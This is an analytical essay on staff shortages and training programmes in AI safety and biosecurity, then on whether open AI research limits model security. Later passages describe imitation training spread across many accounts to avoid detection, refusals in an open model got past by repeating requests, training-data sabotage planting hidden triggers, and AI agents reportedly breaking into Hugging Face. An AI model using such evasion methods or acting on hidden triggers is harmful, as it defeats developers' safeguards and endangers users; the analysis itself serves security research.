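Two searches give some idea of how long posts stay unfilled. Open Philanthropy looked for its security expert for more than a year without success, while SecureBio found a head of partnerships in at most about seven months. These searches were years apart and in different professions, and two are far too few to show a trend. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot could presumably have given the dates of dozens more searches.

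Employers could also report how many people applied for each post and how many of them were good enough to hire. The second number matters more, because a post can attract 300 applicants whether or not good candidates are scarce. If only one of the 300 could do the job well and that person goes elsewhere, the employer has no one to hire. If 30 could do it well, the employer has no shortage, and the successful applicant's counterfactual impact may be small.

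The evidence on pay is mixed. BlueDot says the organisations it spoke to cannot match the salaries of big technology companies. 80,000 Hours says that even nonprofits and small companies in AI security can offer about as much as other security jobs, that frontier developers pay a lot, and that government pays less. Both may be right, because an ordinary security job pays less than one at a big technology company. If so, a small nonprofit could attract someone from a bank's security team but still lose a candidate to Google.

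None of this shows whether pay is rising. The salary in Epoch AI's advertisement for an IT and security specialist is a single observation. Testing for a shortage using pay would require tracking salaries for similar jobs over several years and checking whether they rose faster than those of comparable workers outside the field. If salaries rose at frontier developers but not at nonprofits, that would suggest a lack of nonprofit funding more than a lack of capable people.

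Recruitment figures from governments would be especially useful because official pay scales often prevent agencies from competing on salary. For American biosecurity, the available figures are mostly about departures, such as those from the National Institutes of Health. These departures probably put experienced people on the job market while reducing the number of posts. A government can have too few experts because it cannot attract them, but also because it has dismissed them or does not want to pay for them.

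Researchers could answer some of these questions with existing methods. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, trained a machine learning program to recognise job advertisements for people who develop AI systems. It applied the program to American advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026 and found 331,445 such advertisements in 2025. It also used a separate set of employee profiles to estimate the workforce at about 519,000 in March 2026.

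Nearly two advertisements for every three workers does not by itself show a severe shortage, because some advertisements may be for replacements and the total does not show how long jobs stayed open. CSET's workforce figure is also much smaller than earlier estimates because CSET separates people who build AI from those who use AI tools in other jobs or whose work AI might change. Even among technical workers, a stricter definition changes the count substantially.

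Someone could adapt the method of CSET's study, which was not about safety, to advertisements for AI security or biosecurity jobs, recording how long each stayed online and what salary it offered. These fields are small enough that one person could probably do most of this by hand. The results would miss jobs filled through personal contacts, and an advertisement may disappear because the employer gave up rather than because it hired someone. They would still be more informative than general statements that people are hard to find.

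### Statistics from cybersecurity and biotechnology

People who argue that security experts are scarce often mention a worldwide cybersecurity "gap" of several million workers. The figure comes from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. ISC2 subtracts the existing workforce from the number of people that organisations would need to be properly secure, relying largely on a survey of people who work in security.

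Critics object that this measures how many people security staff think their organisations need, while a shortage depends on how many people employers are trying to hire. If a hospital has four security staff and money for a fifth, but their manager thinks it needs ten, its gap is six people even though it has only one vacancy. A qualified applicant might fill that vacancy tomorrow, and the other five people are missing because the hospital can't or won't fund them. Critics also point to trained beginners who cannot find a first job, which would be strange if employers wanted to hire millions more people.

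The hospital may well be too exposed to attack, so the gap can still be some evidence of need. ISC2 has a reason to publicise the gap, because it sells certifications and training to people who want to enter the profession.

Even a well-measured shortage across the whole security profession would be weak evidence of a shortage in work on catastrophic risk. Few security staff have defended anything against a state that targeted it specifically, so a frontier developer could struggle to hire someone to protect model weights from an intelligence agency even if ordinary security jobs attract plenty of applicants. A famous AI company could also attract many strong candidates during a profession-wide shortage. The general market does affect small nonprofits, which have to compete with its salaries.

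There are similar claims of a shortage in biotechnology. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Build the Biotechnology Workforce of the Future* says that American industry has not had enough workers familiar with new vaccine platforms, AI-driven biotechnology, cell and gene therapies, and precision medicine. The commission says demand for these workers has been major and sustained since 2017. It also found that the federal government has very few biotechnology experts, many of whom are busy running existing programmes, and very few senior officials trained in the life sciences.

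The commission wants the United States to stay ahead of China in biotechnology, which gives it a reason to emphasise what the country lacks. Its recommendations cover school education and immigration as well as jobs. Some of its findings are still relevant to biosecurity. Someone who can develop a vaccine platform for a drug company could also develop one for pandemic preparedness, and an official who understands biology can better judge rules on DNA synthesis.

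If a company needs people to develop cancer therapies, a biosecurity nonprofit may face strong competition for laboratory staff, but that does not mean it has unfilled posts. Even so, SecureBio has recruited from other industries. The lack of biologists in senior government jobs could have several causes. For example, presidents choose many of these officials and may prefer people with other backgrounds, even if many biologists would accept the jobs.

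### Grading the evidence

| Source | Sample | What was measured | The source's interest | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton | Three estimates, mostly from lists of organisations | Full-time equivalents working directly on existential risk from AI | 80,000 Hours encourages people to enter the field | Good evidence that the field was small in early 2023; none about vacancies |
| The 2025 count of AI safety staff | 115 listed organisations | Full-time equivalents, estimated from websites | None stated; MATS supplied some data | Fair evidence of at least about a thousand workers; poor coverage of security |
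| 80,000 Hours on the size of the field | Not stated | Its own estimate of "a few thousand" people | Wants more people to work on AI risk | Weak evidence of a larger total under a broader definition |
| The count of about 160 in biosecurity | No published list | People whose full-time job is reducing the worst biological risks | The author works for a funder that wants more project leaders | Fair evidence that a narrow community is small; none about vacancies |
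| BlueDot Impact | More than ten hiring managers | The kinds of people they struggle to find | Promotes its own course to applicants | Some evidence that experienced, independent people are scarce |
| 80,000 Hours on AI security | Not stated | A judgement about where demand is greatest | Advises people to apply for these jobs | Weak evidence about which specialities are scarcest |
| CSET | US job advertisements and employee profiles | Demand for AI developers and their number | Plans further workforce research and a tool using its definition | Good evidence about the size of the AI workforce; none about safety jobs |
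| ISC2's workforce gap | A survey of security staff | Extra staff that organisations would need | Sells certifications and training | Weak evidence of need across cybersecurity; none about catastrophic risk |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | US industry and federal government | Demand for biotechnology skills and expertise in government | Wants national investment in biotechnology | Some evidence of wider demand; almost none about biosecurity jobs |

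Experienced people who can lead work with little guidance are probably scarce in AI safety, and senior security specialists seem likely to be scarce too. Hiring managers have described this problem to both BlueDot and MATS, though the two organizations are connected and may have spoken to some of the same employers. The evidence for a general shortage that includes beginners is much weaker.

This leaves an individual applicant with a lot of uncertainty. In the earlier example, the engineer's application to a biosecurity nonprofit is worth 4.8 units a year if the post has a 5% chance of otherwise staying empty, and 10.4 if the chance is 40%. The published evidence is not precise enough for her to know which chance is closer to the truth, but the nonprofit could tell her how many good candidates it turned away the last time it hired for a similar post.

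## Why do capable applicants struggle to find these jobs, and do training programmes help?

An employer can be short of staff and still turn away good applicants if it has nobody to supervise them. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so an organisation may have money for more staff but too few senior researchers to mentor them. A few larger organisations could have trained more people, but internal rules limited the number of posts.

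A bad hire takes up these senior people's time, which helps explain why employers want people who can work independently. Employers most trust their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Each employer's caution is reasonable, but if they all leave training beginners to others, there will be few experienced people to hire later.

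### A model of the supervision bottleneck

This model uses invented numbers to show how the bottleneck limits growth.

- The field has 100 senior people, and each supervises two juniors.
- Juniors need supervision for four years. Half of them then become supervisors, and the other half work on their own or leave.
- Every year, 600 capable people apply for junior posts.

There are 200 junior posts, so 50 juniors finish each year and free up 50 posts. Of those 50, 25 become supervisors and take on two juniors each, which creates another 50 posts. So the field can hire 100 people a year, and it turns away 500 capable applicants. After four years it has 200 senior people.

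In general, the number of seniors grows by a factor of 1 + *pj* every *T* years, where *j* is the number of juniors per senior, *p* is the share of juniors who become supervisors and *T* is the length of training. The table changes one assumption at a time. Each version starts with all its junior posts full.

| Version | Hired in the first year | Capable applicants turned away | Seniors after 12 years |
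|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 100 | 500 | 800 |
| Twice as many applicants | 100 | 1,100 | 800 |
| 50 extra seniors at the start | 150 | 450 | 1,200 |
| Three juniors per senior | 188 | 412 | about 1,560 |
| Three years of training | 133 | 467 | 1,600 |

Doubling the number of applicants doesn't make the field grow faster, because there are no extra posts for them. The number of applicants limits growth only once the field can hire all 600 capable people a year, which takes until the thirteenth year under the original assumptions. Extra senior staff give the field a head start, but it still doubles every four years. The last two changes raise its growth rate, so their benefits compound.

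These two changes could also reduce the share of juniors who go on to supervise. If seniors with three juniors had so little time for each that only a third became supervisors, the multiplier would be 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, the same as before. Rushed training could have a similar effect. The model also assumes that funders will pay for every post and that employers will still want juniors. The second assumption is doubtful if AI takes over much of juniors' work.

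### What experienced applicants encountered

Recruiting senior people from other professions could give the field a head start, at least in management and policy, where they may already know how to supervise. In 2026, two people who were trying to move into AI safety interviewed 18 experienced professionals attempting the same move and seven of the field's leaders and recruiters. The professionals came from technology, law, government, healthcare and other areas, and averaged 15 years' experience. Most took part because of the pair's earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented.

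Thirteen interviewees described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer was not familiar with their earlier work. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Applicants often received no explanation for their rejection, so they could not tell whether they lacked a skill or had only described it badly.

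Employers also struggled to assess applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job. Spending five minutes on each would take about 56 hours, and one interviewee knew of employers spending only 30 seconds on a CV. Some CVs matched the job description so closely that recruiters doubted they were genuine, and one recruiter spoke to applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Even genuine experience did not always predict performance. At one organisation, people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

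One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. With one vacancy, the employer must reject at least 19 of them even if it makes no mistakes. Five people on the hiring side also described values questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended. An experienced outsider could fail these questions despite having everything the job requires.

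### Do employers know whom they want?

In an earlier study, the same pair looked at how organisations hire "generalists", their term for people who run operations, build organisations or manage research. They contacted about 20 organisations, and 12 replied. By publication, they had one written answer and seven interviews, two of them with the same person. Most of these organisations worked on governance or on training and recruiting people, so the study provides little evidence about technical employers.

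Generalists usually got these jobs through a personal connection. Several participants said open advertising had brought in few applications, or few from people who understood the field. But the shortage was uneven. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half of the roles they filled each year were close to operations. The leader of a small research organisation, however, had solved its latest hiring problem through a referral and no longer considered this a major challenge.

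Employers disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment to the mission first because they thought they could teach the rest. Others put professional skill first and assumed that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries cared about the work. A capable manager from outside the field could therefore impress one employer and fail the first stage at another.

Several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks. One organisation had hired someone with no experience of the field to build relationships with outside institutions, and reported excellent results. A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation was sceptical, arguing that an accountant may never need to understand the field's disagreements about strategy, but that an employer could not safely promote a manager who did not understand them. The argument seems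 right for people who choose research projects, but less convincing for someone who runs payroll or recruitment.

A harsher critic blamed the employers, saying that they cannot define what they need, so they write poor job descriptions and screen for the wrong things. The critic also saw no effort to learn from research teams in established industries, and made the same complaint about the study, which had interviewed only people inside the field. The pair who ran the study accepted that they should look further.

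Their later interviews partly support the critic. Five professionals had seen advertisements that seemed to combine an organisation's leftover tasks into one job, and one described a work test that assessed different skills from those in the job description. A commenter with experience in regulated finance said that employers there accept the occasional bad hire as part of doing business and worry more about leaving a post empty. A bad hire does more harm to a nonprofit with ten staff than to a bank, but so does a post left empty for eight months.

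Employers could share some of the work of assessing applicants. One interviewee suggested learning from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates took a single national assessment that every federal agency recognised, then worked for two paid years in which they and the agency could judge the fit. AI safety has no central body like the federal government to place people, but several small organisations could agree on a common test. Some employers proposed to MATS a four-week work trial, which would let them assess four to five times as many people as longer fellowships do.

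### The main ways in

The older advice is to start on a strong security team at a large technology company or a government agency, where people earn a salary while they learn. But these teams have little reason to record how many people later move into work on catastrophic risk, so this route has no placement rates comparable to those that fellowships advertise.

Research fellowships are shorter. MATS gives fellows a mentor, a stipend and housing, and now has a track in systems security. SPAR pairs part-time participants with mentors on research projects. Kairos, which runs SPAR, expects to accept well over 500 people in one round. For policy and biosecurity, the Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities* (2025) lists several fellowships and who they are for, but not how many applicants are accepted or what fellows do afterwards.

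| Programme | Length | Who can get in |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks; over 80% of fellows then get another 6 to 12 months | About 120 of 2,200 applicants received offers for summer 2026 |
| SPAR | Three months, usually 5 to 20 hours a week | People with or without research experience |
| Horizon Fellowship (policy placements in Washington) | Up to two years | Early- and mid-career professionals |
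| AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships (US government placements) | One year | Scientists and engineers |
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, at Johns Hopkins | Ten months, part time | Graduate students and early-career professionals, preferably with a biosecurity background |
| Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs, at the Council on Strategic Risks | Up to a year, remote | Early- and mid-career professionals |

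About one MATS applicant in 18 received an offer, based on figures from an unsigned analysis that appears to be MATS's own.

Fellowships get around the shortage of supervisors partly by borrowing them from employers. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors, including people from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, for 120 fellows. The mentors are volunteers, and MATS's Ryan Kidd says strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. A programme that trains more people without adding supervisors mostly increases the number of applicants, which doesn't increase growth in the model above. But SPAR says its mentors gain experience managing research, so it may also produce some new supervisors.

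Most programmes are also for researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that this leaves too few people for advocacy and running organisations, and that employers then favour former researchers even in those jobs. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* names only one programme that came close to being designed for mid-career professionals, and its author was unsure whether that programme would run again.

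### What do placement rates prove?

MATS says 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. This figure does not measure how much MATS helped them, because a programme this selective admits many people who would probably have succeeded without it.

Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) examined 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot and Horizon. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual impact relied on asking participants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted. The Talos Fellowship gave numbers, 58 of 83 alumni, but in an appeal for donations.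 Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and reports no stake in any of the programmes.

MATS has published more data on its alumni than most programmes. Its 2024 alumni survey received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of respondents were working on alignment. The share among all alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. The 78% includes 29% who were doing research independently, some of whom may have chosen this while others may have been unable to find a job. MATS also followed a group of fellows who had stayed for an extension in 2024. A third were doing independent research, only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment by that December.

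The survey's evidence about counterfactual impact is even weaker. Of those who answered, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure combines a weak claim with a stronger one. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% would have attended without a stipend, and such motivated people are especially likely to have found another way into the field. Some individual answers are more persuasive. One respondent said the research organisation Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If true, that result could matter more than many ordinary placements.

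Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of the first group and 60% of the second work in AI safety 18 months later. The programme's effect on people near the cut-off would then be about 15 percentage points, not 75. With only 60 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 17 points. The difference could therefore be due to chance, so programmes would need to combine their data.

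In the comments, Kidd objected that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster, and that admitting applicants at random would waste volunteer mentors' time. Thomas-Walters replied that comparing past applicants would not require changing admissions. A commenter who had worked with the training programme ML4Good expected a few top participants to account for most of the benefit, and comparing applicants near the cut-off would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that these people are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. The comparison would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to add places than whether a programme should exist.

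Even a good comparison of applicants would not show whether employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good, and none of the 17 programmes has published evidence on this. But a fellowship may save an employer time by identifying promising people. Of the 123 respondents to MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with providing a reference from a mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to respond, but the answers about references fit what employers say about how they choose candidates.

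Better evidence would be cheap compared with what funders already spend. Kairos has raised $50 million, and in its own "shallow retrospective" it identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. Without the total number of participants and a comparison group, this figure is weak evidence of how well the programmes work. After Thomas-Walters's article, ML4Good published its impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

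### The cost of trying and failing

Most of the professionals interviewed in 2026 had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and networking. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Seven eventually felt unable to keep pursuing the move. Five had focused on their own projects, which could be valuable but may be harder to fund than a job at an established organisation. Much of the available entry-level work was unpaid or poorly paid, so people with savings or a partner's income could keep trying for longer.

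Applicants across the field collectively spend a lot of time just on applications. MATS tells applicants to set aside a few hours for the first stage, and those who reach its coding test need another three to five. If each of the roughly 2,080 people who did not get an offer for summer 2026 spent three hours applying, the total would be about 6,240 hours, or three years of full-time work. MATS encourages people to reapply, and some get in after many attempts, but others will spend this time again without ever getting a place.

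People who get into a fellowship can still be unsure of finding a job. One MATS alumnus had been applying for suitable AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another said the experience had been slightly negative overall and had made them feel they did not belong in the field. In a separate analysis of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, 11% had gone on to do another fellowship. Some of them probably gained useful further training, but others may have been postponing their job search.

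SPAR lets people try the work before giving up a salary, which lowers their financial risk. But 20 hours a week on top of a full-time job is a lot for anyone with a family.

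## Does open AI research limit what security can achieve?

Zabel and Muehlhauser assumed that a thief gains something important by stealing an AI system. A sceptic can reply that guarding one company's files achieves very little, because the thief would soon have got most of the benefit anyway. Companies and universities publish many of the methods behind advanced models, and researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Rivals rediscover ideas that a company tried to keep secret, and they can train an imitation on a better model's answers. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone may download, that match the best closed models of a few months earlier.

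SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes AI progress as a cycle that fits this argument. A leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did, copy it and catch up. SemiAnalysis writes that "nothing stays secret forever", so the only question is how long catching up takes.

### Which leaks can security staff stop?

Security staff have little control over papers, because managers decide what researchers may publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a company can have selfish reasons to allow publication. Publishing builds a researcher's reputation, so a company that forbids it will struggle to recruit the most capable young researchers.

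Rivals can reproduce much of a company's work even when it publishes little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced their own versions within months. They also learned from the release that such a model was possible, which security teams can't hide once a product is on sale.

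Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it. Epoch also found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, used much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They could have skipped most of those experiments if copying had given them everything they needed.

Ideas also spread when researchers change employers. Epoch describes researchers moving from the richest developers to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, although many go the other way. Security staff can limit how much each employee knows, so that one departure reveals less. But researchers who cannot see each other's work will repeat experiments and miss useful ideas, and those who leave will still remember what they worked on. Paying researchers well enough to stay may protect these secrets better than access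 controls do. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Security staff can do more about imitation training, usually called distillation in the industry. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Google has made a similar complaint about Gemini, which one actor allegedly prompted more than 100,000 times, according to Fast Company Middle East. These are accusations by companies against competitors or imitators, but the method does work.

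Training a model to imitate another's outputs works better for some abilities than others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. Epoch reports that after training on R1's outputs, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Models also usually need large amounts of their own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch's rough guess is that imitation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it.

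A security team can look for suspicious accounts, verify customers' identities and limit their usage. Epoch says about 4 billion tokens can be enough to imitate R1, which is 2 million answers at an assumed 2,000 tokens each. Someone with 1,000 accounts could collect them in 100 days by asking 20 questions a day from each, which is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary use. MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, which on the same assumptions would take 500 questions a day from each account. A team that can link accounts could probably prevent the larger collection, or at least make it much slower.

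Security staff at a closed company cannot stop another company from releasing its model weights. They also cannot undo a release, because people will already have copied the weights. How much this limits what security can achieve depends heavily on how capable the released models are.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. It used an index that combines many tests of ability:

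1. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch took the open model with the highest score so far.
2. It looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that open model.
3. It counted the days since then, and averaged the results.

The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of randomly resampled versions of the test data. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have not been gaining on closed ones on this index.

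In its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, only on hacking. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking a program apart to see how it works, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

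AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders, which makes them easier targets than well-defended real ones. AISI's overall estimate of the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

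Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, including one based on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies a similar method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several tests.

| Estimate | What the models did | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
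| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Many tests combined (GLM-5.2 only) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. It also says the result does not show whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability AISI had observed. A later open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test of offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article's headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap.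 A model trained on another model's answers could easily lack skills that the original refuses to show.

The gap may also be larger than the published figures. Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't include them in an index.

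Past lags have varied too widely to help much in choosing between these figures. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 followed the first closed reasoning model by four months.

### How long does preventing a theft delay the thief?

Suppose a thief wants a particular model, and an equally good one will become freely available *L* months later. If the theft succeeds at once, the thief waits no time at all. If it fails, the thief waits *L* months. With a probability of theft *p*, the expected wait is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Better security that lowers the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ therefore adds

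(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

months to the wait. Take a lag of four months and an invented fall in the chance of theft from 60% to 20%. The expected delay is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 months, or about seven weeks. Even perfect security could not delay the thief by more than four months. The gain is smaller still if the theft would have taken a while, since a thief who succeeds after three months saves only one.

Seven weeks is a small benefit from work that can slow a whole company's research. RAND's highest security levels also require equipment that could take years to develop.

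*L* is the most uncertain number here. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two meanings of "the gap". The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. The forward-looking gap is how long open models will take to match today's best closed one. The table gives backward-looking gaps because they can be measured, but a thief cares about the forward-looking gap. The two are equal only if open and closed models improve at the same pace.

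Epoch found that open models were on average 8 points behind on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If open developers progressed at that rate, they would need the same amount of time to reach the current frontier, which would raise the expected delay from 1.6 to 3.4 months.

Whether open models will keep up depends partly on computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Zhipu's chief executive has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep taking on new kinds of work. He thinks open models will stay close in coding, though.

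### What the calculation leaves out

Better security can greatly reduce risk even when the average delay is only seven weeks. If defenders need three months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, the main risk is that an attacker gets the model during those three months. In the example, assuming that any theft happens straight away, better security cuts the chance of this from 60% to 20%.

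In 2026, Anthropic used a lead of this kind to let a small group of partners find and fix flaws in important software with Mythos. It released a public version, Fable, eight weeks later. 80,000 Hours says the American government forced the company to disable Fable within days, citing national security. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model this way. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and a successful theft could remove most of that time.

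A thief may also want a model that nobody has released. The published lags are measured from a closed model's release date. If the developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after release, a thief who steals it at the start of internal use gains seven months. The expected delay becomes 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 months. The delay could be much longer if the developer never releases the model and its rivals don't know what to imitate.

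Security can also increase *L*, because blocking imitation training and protecting unpublished research methods make it harder for open developers to catch up. Suppose this raises the lag from four months to six, while the chance of theft falls from 60% to 20% as before. The thief's expected wait goes from 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 months to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months. Security now delays the thief by 3.2 months, twice the original figure. Stolen methods are particularly valuable because the thief can use them in every later model, while stolen weights go out of date.

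The risk of sabotage does not depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Altered training data can give a model secret goals or plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. 80,000 Hours imagines a sabotaged model redirecting a missile strike or putting hidden flaws into software on millions of machines. An equally good free model would not protect the people who rely on the altered one. It would not protect users' private conversations either, since a thief cannot get those by downloading a rival company's model.

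In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver lists four areas that she thinks need more people: protecting models from theft and alteration, controlling who can use dangerous abilities, checking how others use computing power, and working safely with AI systems that might be untrustworthy. Chaver works at Coefficient Giving, which funds this kind of work, and describes her investigation as relatively shallow. Still, the list shows that much security work has little or nothing to do with keeping secrets.

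The openness objection does apply to controls on who may use dangerous abilities. If a company stops a criminal from using its model to write malware, but a free model can do the same job four months later, the controls have delayed the criminal by four months at most. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests on open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

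### The case for openness

Some people go beyond doubting that secrecy works and think that AI research should be open. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to build very advanced AI in a few hands. Publishing the technology would spread that power, but it would also spread the power to cause harm.

Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were probably good, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost, but he was less sure about the longer term. If developers share code and scientific ideas, their rivals stay close behind, and a developer with a narrow lead may feel unable to use any safety method that slows it down. The answer could also depend on whether someone cares mainly about people alive today or gives equal weight to future generations. Openness about safety methods and about a developer's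 goals seemed better to him by either standard, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans.

Bostrom's worry about races is a stronger argument for keeping research secret than for security in general. It is also in tension with the earlier argument that better protection for model weights gives states more reason to race, though both effects could be real.

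Computer security has its own tradition of openness. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key should need to be secret, because soldiers can change a key far more easily than a whole system. Open designs also let outsiders find mistakes before an enemy does. This is a good reason for AI developers to publish how they protect their models and how their safeguards work, but a much weaker reason to publish model weights, which are closer to what the security protects than to the design of the security itself.

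*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examines when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing does less damage if attackers would have made the same discovery themselves. It does more good if defenders can turn the knowledge into a fix and get it to everyone who needs it. Software companies can often do this with an update. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way, because some of the harms it makes possible have no simple fix.

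A small model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose an attack on unprepared defenders does 100 units of damage. Let *q* be the chance that attackers discover a flaw without help, and *f* the share of the damage that defenders prevent if they know about it.

- If nobody publishes, the expected damage is 100*q*.
- If someone publishes, attackers certainly know, and the damage is 100(1 − *f*).
- If someone tells only the defenders, it is 100*q*(1 − *f*).

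Publication is better than silence when *f* is greater than 1 − *q*. With *q* at 80% and *f* at 60%, silence leads to 80 units of damage and publication to 40. If defenders could prevent only a tenth of the damage, publication would lead to 90 units and silence would be better. Telling only the defenders leads to less damage than either, with 32 units in the first case and 72 in the second, as long as none of them leaks the information. Anthropic tried something like this when it gave Mythos to selected partners. The approach is less attractive if the company picks the wrong partners and leaves out others with systems to defend.

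AI may be making publication riskier even in ordinary software. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before Mozilla had shipped them to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In the model above, attackers can now exploit the published information before *f* has had time to rise. Developers could publish fixes only when they ship them, but outsiders would then have less opportunity to check them first.

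Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, though he has an interest in this view because his company hosts open models. In the same article, a critic, Papadatos, considers the claim overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a criminal group can.

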